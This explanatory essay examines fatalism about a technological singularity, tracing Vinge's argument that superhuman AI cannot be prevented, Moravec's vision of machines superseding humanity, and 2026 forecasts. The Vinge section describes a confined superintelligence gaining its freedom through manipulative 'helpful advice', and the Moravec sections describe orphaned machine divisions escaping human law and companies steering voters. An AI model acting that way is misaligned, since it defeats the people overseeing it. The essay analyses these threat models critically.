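# Fatalism and resignation about a technological singularity

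## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to be fatalist about one?

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines, or technologically enhanced human minds, exceed human intelligence and drive further progress themselves. People who expect one disagree about when it will come, what would cause it and whether it would be good. Some, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, have concluded that nobody can stop it and that humanity should accept losing its place to machines. This position combines several beliefs, and a person can hold some of them while rejecting the rest.

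### The idea and its name

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* defines it as a point where a graphed equation veers towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Physicists' models include one at the centre of a black hole.

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to human history, though his remark survives only in a paraphrase by his friend Ulam. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be bringing humanity close to "some essential singularity" beyond which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation only one sentence, and did not mention thinking machines or claim that the singularity was inevitable.

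Half a century earlier, the historian Henry Adams had reached a similar idea. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how he generalised the rate at which coal extraction doubled into a "Law of Acceleration" and predicted that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,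 so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was not a fatalist. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Using a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But Good was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

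The black-hole image dates from 1983, when Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, wrote in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* that the coming transition would be as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The piece is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*. Vinge explained in a 2001 interview that once machines match people, "the creative impetus would not be from us". People can guess roughly what other people will invent because they can think along the same lines, but they cannot do this for a mind far cleverer than their own. Good had made the same point in passing when he declined to guess what principles would govern machines designed by other machines.

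Later writers moved the image from the centre of the black hole to its edge, the event horizon, from behind which no light escapes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky listed the event horizon as one of three schools of thought about the singularity, along with the intelligence explosion and accelerating change. As Yudkowsky (2007) described it, the strong form of the accelerating-change school holds that technology follows smooth curves that people can use to make forecasts, which contradicts the event-horizon school's central claim that forecasting fails.

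The image of a black hole can also mislead readers into thinking that a singularity is unavoidable. A black hole hides what is inside it, but it also pulls things in, and a reader who accepts the comparison because the future is hard to see can assume the pull as well without noticing. A ship that has not yet crossed the horizon can still steer away, even though it cannot see past it.

### Four claims that people run together

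Much of the confusion about singularity fatalism goes away once the following are kept apart:

- The inevitability claim: superhuman intelligence will come into existence whatever anyone does to prevent it.
- The expectation of supersession: if it does, humanity will lose its place as the most capable and powerful kind of being. Extinction may or may not follow.
- The unpredictability claim: people cannot foresee what the world will be like after the singularity.
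- Resignation: giving up the attempt to prevent or shape the outcome.

The first three are beliefs about the world, which may be true or false, while resignation is an attitude, or a policy when someone recommends it to others.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to build in a small town. The town's grocer may believe that the supermarket will open whatever anyone does, that it will replace the grocery as the main shop, and that nobody can say what the high street will look like afterwards. The grocer may also give up. Many people in that position would hold all three beliefs and give up, but none of the four requires the others.

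One grocer is sure the supermarket will open, because the chain is rich and will find another site if the council refuses this one. This grocer saw the same chain open in the next town and knows what to expect, but counts on staying the main shop by selling better food and is already bargaining with local farms. A second grocer is convinced that a supermarket would take most of the trade, as it did in the next town, but thinks the council could well refuse permission, and so is collecting signatures. A third has no idea what a supermarket would do to the town and no fixed view on whether it will come, and might ask the council to wait for a proper study. A fourth, who is tired, might think that the application could be beaten, that the shop would survive either way and that the effects are easy to foresee, and still stay home from the planning meeting.

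People can be resigned without believing that resistance is hopeless. The tired grocer is an example, and arguing that resistance could work would not get this grocer out of the house.

### Fatalism, determinism and forecasting

In everyday speech, fatalism means resignation towards something that seems inevitable. Philosophers usually mean the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. Neither sense suits the singularity very well. The everyday sense includes resignation by definition, so nobody could be a fatalist and keep working, and the philosophical sense covers every event, not just the singularity.

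In a narrower and more useful sense, fatalism about an outcome is the belief that it will happen whatever one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives a similar definition, which allows for fatalism about some events and not others. The claim that a singularity is inevitable is fatalism of this kind about one event.

Determinism, unlike fatalism, is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Open Education Alberta's *Determinism* illustrates the difference with a pot of water that is fated to boil at 11:22. It will boil then even if somebody tries to empty it at 11:21 or carries it as far as possible from any source of heat. In a deterministic world, the pot boils at 11:22 because somebody put it on the heat in time, and the water would stay cold if nobody had.

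The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished fatalism from determinism in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview with the magazine Reason: "Fatalism is determinism with you left out." He gave the example of a baseball thrown at a person's head. It is going to hit, until the person sees it and ducks. The ducking had causes, but it still prevented the hit. So a determinist who thinks the present state of the universe already settles whether there will be a singularity has as much reason to act as anybody else, because human actions are among the things that settle it.

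*Fatalism* (Craig, 1998) describes the general doctrine that human action has no influence on the future as barely coherent on its face, and suggests that it may be no more than an expression of resigned acceptance. Fatalism about a single event can be coherent, as in the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does. But a technological singularity would require people to design, pay for and switch on a machine, and if everyone stopped, the machine would not appear. Calling the singularity inevitable can therefore mean at most that no single person, company or government could prevent it, because others would carry on. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives roughly this reason. This is a claim about rivalry and the difficulty of reaching agreements, so evidence can count for or against it, unlike a claim about fate.

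A person can also confidently forecast a singularity without being a fatalist. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers, who call a transformation by AI inevitable, from "weak" believers, who call it likely. They count the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a weak believer because his forecast depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence turning out to be technically feasible. The two views differ by more than the difference between a probability of 95 per cent and one of 100. A forecaster's probability already includes a guess about what people will do, so it should change if they do something else, whereas a fatalist holds that it would stay the same.

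An event is not unavoidable just because someone correctly forecast it. Someone who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National would have been right, but the win was not inevitable. Confident forecasters can also be wrong. Ulam recalled that von Neumann correctly predicted most of the political events leading up to the Second World War. He also recalled that after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but none did.

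Unpredictability has no bearing on whether the future is fixed. A deterministic world can be too complicated for anyone inside it to predict, and parts of an indeterministic world can be regular enough to predict. So if we cannot predict what would follow a singularity, we cannot infer from this whether it can be stopped.

### Despairing, calm and glad

Resignation comes in at least three moods, and different arguments would change a person's mind in each. The philosopher Earl Conee observed in *Fatalism* that people try to resign themselves to fated things that look bad and are glad about fated things that look good.

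The despairing person thinks the outcome terrible and resistance useless. Evidence that resistance might work would give this person a strong reason to resist. A calmly resigned person can have the same low opinion of the outcome but has stopped minding, or has decided that minding does no good, much as people come to terms with old age. The glad person thinks that the machines *ought* to take over. Learning that somebody could prevent this would not change the glad person's mind, except perhaps by making prevention seem a threat. Changing it would take an argument about value, because the claim that a takeover is inevitable plays almost no part in the position. Gladness can also stop being resignation, since a person who welcomes the outcome may work to hasten it.

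Resignation was familiar enough by the mid-1990s for people to mock it. A 1994 item in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, also cited in the dictionary, describes an illness whose sufferers talk excitedly about the Singularity and how pointless it is to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. A passage in Ken MacLeod's 1996 novel *The Stone Canal* expresses the opposite view, that people would one day control the Singularity as they had learned to control fire.

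### Butler and Turing

The expectation that machines will supersede humanity is much older than the word "singularity". In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines*, as the letter was titled, describes machines as a new kingdom of life alongside the animal and the vegetable. Butler argues that people are building their own successors in "the supremacy of the earth", and he calls the outcome "simply a question of time". He expects humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. They will probably be better off, he thinks, because the machines will treat them kindly, needing human hands to feed, repair and reproduce them.

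Butler's next paragraph calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine of every sort, although the passage before it, read alone, suggests calm or even glad resignation. Butler adds that anyone who says this is impossible only proves that the servitude has begun and that people are already "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

The letter is partly a joke, and it contradicts itself. Butler says no philosophic mind can doubt that the machines will win, yet he calls for a war against them that would be pointless if their victory were certain. The joke still has a serious point, because Butler treats "it can't be stopped" as a symptom of having already given in. He never claims that the future is unpredictable, and he describes life under the machines in detail.

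Alan Turing returned to Butler in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). Most of the talk is about how one might educate a machine. Its last paragraph turns to the consequences, assuming "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines are a genuine possibility. Turing thought that building them would meet great opposition, especially from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Once the method had started, though, he thought the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had used the ideas from his letter.

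Turing's remark is conditional, though it is often quoted as a prophecy. He said that people should expect to be superseded if they build such machines. He did not say that they were bound to build them or that the opposition would fail, and he offered no advice on what to do. The book he cited is about a country whose people took the danger seriously and destroyed their machines.

### From belief to inaction

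A person can accept any of the three beliefs and still try to change things, so arguing from them to resignation takes a further step. Two such steps are common. The first is that effort cannot alter what is certain to happen, so effort is wasted. This descends from what ancient philosophers called the idle argument. It requires more than certainty that the machines will come, because when they come and how well they are used might still depend on what people do. The second is that nobody can predict what any action will lead to after the singularity, so no action is better than any other. This follows only if our ignorance is so deep that nobody can say even whether a given action makes human survival more likely.

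## What did Vernor Vinge say could not be prevented?

Vinge's best-known statement of the inevitability claim is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Its subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, does not sound fatalistic. In the abstract he asks whether people can avoid progress toward a singularity and, if they can't, whether they can guide events so as to survive. He answers no to the first question, on one condition, and never fully answers the second.

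### Four routes and a date

Vinge thought that technology would soon produce beings more intelligent than humans, and he saw four ways it might happen. Computers might "wake up". Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He was more confident because there were several routes, so if one failed, the others would remain.

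The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge predicted from that trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. But the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years predicting it was thirty years away. So Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

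Vinge expected runaway change once there were minds smarter than ours. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought smarter minds would bring another jump of that size, and that developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers noticed the difficulty early because their job is to write specific stories about what technology will do. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set superhuman minds millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. In a 1995 interview with Wired, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, Vinge called everything beyond that point "completely unknowable", though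 his 1993 essay contains some fairly detailed guesses about life after it.

### The argument that nobody can stop it

The part of the essay headed "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?" is short. Put as numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. The singularity may turn out to be impossible, in which case it will not happen.
2. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic.
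3. The advantage is so large that anyone who forbids such advances only makes sure that someone else gets them first.
4. So progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it.
5. Therefore, if the singularity can happen, it will.
6. Once superhuman machines exist, people will not be able to keep them confined.
7. Building rules into the machines will not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make them less capable, and competition would favour machines without the rules.

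Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against thinking machines. He also described a 1992 workshop at the Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer manufacturer, where people generally agreed that minds could exist outside biological tissue but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Most accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings of computer power, while closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about thirty-three. If the gap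 was that large, Vinge wrote, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and nothing would ever wake up.

The 1993 essay claims that a singularity is inevitable if it is possible. Nature or the difficulty of the engineering might rule it out, but laws and customs would not.

Vinge gave only a few sentences to his argument that laws and customs could not prevent the singularity. It rests on each advance in automation being valuable in itself, so people can help bring about a superhuman machine without wanting one. A hospital that buys better diagnostic software, for example, is paying for progress towards such a machine. He mentioned Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids machines in the likeness of the human mind, and thought that a real ban would only change who got there first. This is plausible for a ban in one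 country, but less obviously true when every government is in "deadly fear" of the same thing, and Vinge did not say why frightened rivals could not agree to stop.

Vinge also added human competition to his argument late, ten years after his 1983 *Omni* piece. Fisher and Severini point out that he had already treated the singularity as inevitable in that piece, where he wrote that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

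Even if nobody can prevent superhuman machines, people might still hope to control them. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, had suggested confining them so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. You have about a year to think for every half-minute of theirs. Vinge thought that within a few years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also thought that a better kind of mind would differ from ours far more profoundly than a sped-up human mind does. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would reach any human insight.

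Vinge's objection to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, relies on rivalry, as his objection to bans does. If rivals could agree on limits, both objections would weaken, and only the prisoner argument would still stand. That argument concerns machines that already exist, so it gives no reason to think that people must build them.

Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". He thought humanity might die out, and that there could be worse outcomes. Larger systems might use minds of human ability as components. Some of these minds might only process signals, and others might be so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital.

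### What the avalanche leaves open

Immediately after repeating that people cannot prevent the singularity, Vinge writes, "And yet: we are the initiators." He says that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that people have the freedom to establish the initial conditions and make things happen in ways that are "less inimical than others". He adds that it may not be clear what the right nudge is, then lists things to try.

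Avalanche patrols work in much the same way. They can't hold the snow on a loaded slope and treat it as certain to come down at some point, so they close the road and set off the avalanche themselves. They still have many decisions to make, including when to close the road and when to trigger the slide.

Vinge thought the singularity's arrival was fixed in a similar sense. He also expected the new era to be deeply strange however well people managed its beginning, because minds that can copy, merge and resize themselves would not fit ideas of good and evil based on separate individuals. He thought the amount of harm it would do was only partly fixed. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors and treat kindly anyone who chose to stay as they were.

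The nudge he had in mind was what he called intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make people smarter instead of building an intelligent machine from scratch. He thought this was probably the easier road, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It was also already under way, though nobody called it that. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

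Most of the projects he proposed were modest. He wanted programs that combined human intuition with computer power on problems people usually left to machines alone, chess tournaments that admitted teams of people and computers, and software to help a group keep its attention on a task. He rated the internet as the fastest-moving of his projects. His more ambitious proposals involved direct links to the brain. He wrote that a link carrying only 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke victims, while a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. Pushing a grid of electrodes into an adult brain would not achieve that, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

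Vinge had hoped his list of proposals would include "some clearly safer approaches", but by the end he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options. An early reader had warned him that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also conceded that a machine designed from scratch might be gentler than an amplified person, because humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression.

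Vinge is hard to class as resigned. He believed that nobody could stop the singularity if it was possible, that humanity would lose its dominant place, and that people could foresee little of what would follow, but he still spent a large part of the essay on research proposals. He never showed that any of them would improve the outcome. In the avalanche passage, he says that people will affect what happens, but he gives them no way to tell a good nudge from a bad one.

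### Second thoughts, 2003 to 2010

Vinge annotated the essay in 2003 and said he still found the dates reasonable. He also thought he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to write the software. He proposed a half-serious law for such a world, in which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to that maximum, so even if computers kept doubling in power at regular intervals, software would improve only at a steady rate. Programmers would face hundreds of years of old code, and there would be no runaway improvement.

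Vinge's other important addition was that whether planning could make any difference might depend on how long the transition took. In a "hard takeoff", superhuman minds would take control within a few hundred hours, leaving very little room for planning. He thought the most nightmarish version would be the climax of an arms race between two states. A "soft takeoff" would last decades or perhaps more than a century, and people could plan and experiment as they went. He said the avalanche image applied to the hard takeoff. This qualifies the 1993 passage considerably, since the freedom to set initial conditions is worth much less if the rest of the transition takes only about two weeks.

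In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe. He still thought banning research was futile. He advised trying for a soft takeoff through intelligence amplification, which might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. Since nobody could ban secret military work on amplification, he wanted much more encouragement for public work, with the benefits going to as many people as possible. He also mentioned that his friend Mike Gannis distrusted amplified humans and joked that, if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

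In 1993 Vinge said that the singularity would happen if it could. His later phrase "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" weakens that claim, because it allows that a catastrophe such as nuclear war might prevent a singularity that was otherwise possible.

Vinge considered the alternatives to a singularity in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. It describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which ever larger software projects collapse, demand for better chips dries up, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts in old people's homes are asking where the singularity went. Vinge then sketched three futures for humanity without one: a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a long golden age with a high standard of living for everyone, and a repeating cycle in which civilisation falls and recovers. He found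 the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth and research into longer lives.

Vinge could be this specific because he had left out superhuman minds. If they arrived, he told the audience, later events would be as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, and long-term thinking would be impractical almost by definition. This is probably the closest he came to resignation, and it applies only to planning for what happens after they arrive.

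David Orban interviewed Vinge in 2008 and published the transcript after Vinge's death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). In it Vinge said that what humanity does is "important in affecting the outcome", especially if the transition takes years. He thought attempts to suppress a technology almost never succeed and tend to leave it with elites or the military. He was wary of planning because nobody could trace causes and effects well enough to know which things were most dangerous. He expected this ignorance to reduce some people to "quivering inaction" and turn others into fanatics for suppression, and he wanted neither. He preferred to rely on the combined judgement of the very large number of well-meaning people on the internet.

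He also recalled meeting Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said except the word "singularity", because he thought the transition would be smooth and easy to follow for anyone taking part. Moravec told him, "I intend to ride that curve."

In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) used the avalanche comparison again, this time to describe how the field looked to him from year to year, with so many projects moving at once. Hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one route or another, many without knowing it, and he considered this breadth one of the strongest arguments that the singularity was likely. He still thought that people were well enough placed to keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. He suggested that machines might even want to keep ordinary humans around as a backup in case of disaster. He also repeated the window of 2005 to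 2030.

### The window in 2026

Four years of that window remain. The explanation of failure that Vinge took most seriously was that people would be unable to make software keep up with hardware, which would begin an "Age of Failed Dreams". The evidence has gone against this, and computers now do long programming jobs by themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks and scores the difficulty of each by how long people took to finish it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original chart, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. A November update that adds much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities needed for AI research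 are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure.

That is still some way short of the singularity Vinge defined in his later talks, which requires minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that everyday work is much messier than a benchmark. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI's models manage inside the company, and 41 times for Google's models.

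Forecasters disagree about whether a singularity will occur within Vinge's window. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. Vinge's singularity requires more capable AI than this, so if the panel is right, it will very probably not occur within his window. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to handle tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, and before the survey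 closed, one had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has instead shortened his forecast. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that machines are already good at, because researchers can test whether a new method works without a deep theory of why. If he is right, the dates Vinge gave in 1993 will prove very accurate.

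In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. This is close to the question Vinge raised in 2003 about how much time people would have. An explosion lasting months would be much slower than his hard takeoff, which takes a few hundred hours, but would still leave far less time than the decades he thought people could use to plan.

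The forecasters with the earliest dates do not share Vinge's view of prevention. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with machines, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Vinge attached no such condition to his window, because he thought nobody could make a slowdown last. Kokotajlo, one of these forecasters, told Patel that humanity will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially.

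## Why did Hans Moravec expect machines to replace humanity, and accept it?

Hans Moravec had already spent years trying to get a robot across a room when he told Vinge in 1982 that he intended to ride the curve. He recalled in *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for the magazine Wired, that his best machine of 1979 reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. He had since helped to found the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Like Vinge, he thought rivalry made intelligent machines impossible to stop, but he differed from Vinge in describing in detail what would come afterwards and looking forward to it.

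### The genetic takeover

Moravec set out his case in *Mind Children* (1988), named for the intelligent machines he regarded as humanity's offspring. His argument starts with inheritance. Our distant ancestors passed on almost everything through their genes, but people also pass on a growing body of non-genetic knowledge, stored in their heads, libraries and computers. Moravec called this knowledge "culture" and thought that printing and later inventions had greatly sped up its evolution.

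Culture still needs people, because somebody has to read the books and repair the computers. But machines do more of this work every year, and Moravec expected that they would eventually maintain, copy and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec wrote that our DNA would find itself "out of a job", and he called the change a "genetic takeover" because one carrier of inheritance replaces another.

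The first step of the argument has gained some academic support. Nautilus reported in 2025 that Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, think culture has overtaken genes as the main influence on human evolution. But they are describing how people adapt, and culture can change faster than genes while still depending on people. Languages, for example, change faster than their speakers' genes but could not survive without speakers. Moravec's second step requires machines that can run mines, factories and power stations by themselves. Even if engineers build such machines, people could go on living when their work is no longer needed.

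Moravec sided with culture partly because, he wrote, too much of what a person has learned disappears at death, while the person's genes usually survive in children and relatives.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec arrived at his dates by comparing computers with the eye. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. He scaled this up to ten trillion a second for the whole brain, equal to ten thousand supercomputers of the time or, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a million personal computers. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a millionfold improvement to take forty, and a personal computer to match the brain in about 2034. Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books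 in 1990, objected that people know too little about what the parts of the brain do for such scaling to be very convincing.

The robots would come in four generations. Computing power is in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Generation | Years | Power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Getting around ordinary buildings and handling objects |
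| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

The last power figure comes from the 1994 version. The 1993 one has 3,000,000, probably a slip, since every other step is about thirtyfold.

If a first-generation robot finds a kitchen worktop too small for a task, it fails, and its owner has to clear a space or buy new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then finds its own way round the problem. A third-generation robot practises in simulation and will probably succeed at the first real attempt. If a fourth-generation robot is told that the bath is running, it works out that the bath will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

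Moravec had pushed back his dates before. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to equal people by the mid-1980s, and that in about 1978 he added another twenty years. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away. Moravec answered that his date for the hardware had moved up from 2030 to about 2025. He also said that he had grown conservative with age and that younger developers might need less than thirty years.

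Nobody was selling a general-purpose robot of the first kind by 2010. Moravec also expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, but the programs that now do research mathematics were developed without bodies.

### Retirement from birth

Moravec told Platt that by about 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He expected trouble long before robots reached that point. Robots do not go to restaurants or buy haircuts, so money would pile up in automated industries and stop flowing back to the people who sell services. At the extreme, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford. The owners would still have an income, but he thought everybody else would vote for a change.

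His solution was to tax the robot companies and pay out the money as pensions. Governments would gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He pointed to Kuwait to show that people can live contentedly on wealth they do not produce, because foreign workers there already filled the role he expected robots to fill.

Moravec told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he saw "no alternative but retirement". In the same interview he called for redistribution, despite what he called his free-market reflexes, and for international regulations to make robot companies pay taxes wherever they settled. He thought people could not avoid retirement, but that politics could settle its terms.

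The pensions would last only as long as the companies obeyed. Moravec wanted people to keep the vote to themselves and to build all of company law into the companies' software, so that the machines would have no wish to cheat. Vinge thought competition would favour machines without such rules. Moravec's plan tries to deal with this through "police" clauses, under which law-abiding companies would together refuse to trade with a rogue company or, if necessary, attack it. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to fix the failure of the first, and Moravec agreed that the system was unstable.

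He described another weakness without treating it as one. The companies would study their customers' minds in great detail and steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". But those customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the companies, and a company that can steer what people buy can presumably also steer how they vote.

### The Exes

Moravec expected companies to move their boldest research into space to avoid high taxes on large and dangerous facilities. A small group of robots on an asteroid could build everything else a research division needed from local materials. The parent company would control the division, but if the company went bankrupt, the division would carry on with nobody in charge and redesign itself as it liked.

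He called these orphaned divisions "Exes", and used the same word for people who had turned themselves into machines. Under his rules, anyone who wanted to go far beyond human limits would have to give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up home in space.

Exes have no voters or police to restrain them, and one that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten. Moravec told Platt that the exes would fit ever more thinking into less matter, until a warmly glowing region of space spread towards Earth. He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He placed this stage in 2100 and beyond. Vinge's objection to built-in rules therefore holds in Moravec's own story, though later and further from Earth.

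### Mosquitoes and lawmakers

Moravec told Platt two things that are hard to reconcile. When Platt challenged him about the instability of the robot economy, he said, "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it." He added that writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Later, when Platt asked whether Moravec's work was manipulative, Moravec said people like him might have a little influence but were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

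The two are easier to reconcile because they involve different actors and different goals. The mosquitoes are individual enthusiasts, and the boulder they push is technological progress as a whole. Whole societies would make the laws, which concern how people live with the machines after they arrive. Moravec made this distinction himself in the 1998 interview, where he wrote that stopping machine evolution had become practically impossible 10,000 years ago, when the first city-states began to compete, and that people would do far better to "steer it".

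In *Robot*, the successor to *Mind Children*, Moravec held the same view. He considered intelligent machines inevitable in the near term, "barring cataclysms", and thought that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first by creating "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, though this would take planning and constant upkeep.

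In Moravec's account, people can't prevent their eventual replacement, but they can still shape the period before it. Somebody born in 2040 could live for sixty years before the Exes became a danger, and whether those years were comfortable or wretched would depend on laws that nobody has yet written.

It is less clear that the end is fixed. In Moravec's story, voters bind superintelligent companies to human law for decades, then lose everything because bankrupt companies leave their space divisions running. Legislators who could bind the companies could surely also require a division to shut down when its parent fails. Moravec might answer that some country would drop this requirement to attract companies. But that country would have the same reason to drop the other laws, and then the retirement would fail too. His story works only if countries cooperate enough to sustain the pensions but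 not enough to prevent the escape.

The best defence of his position is that no safeguard lasts forever. If the chance that something escapes is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a century without an escape is about 37 per cent, and the chance of a thousand years without one is almost zero. If better laws cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a safe century rises to about 90 per cent. An escape is still practically certain eventually, but the average wait grows from a hundred years to a thousand.

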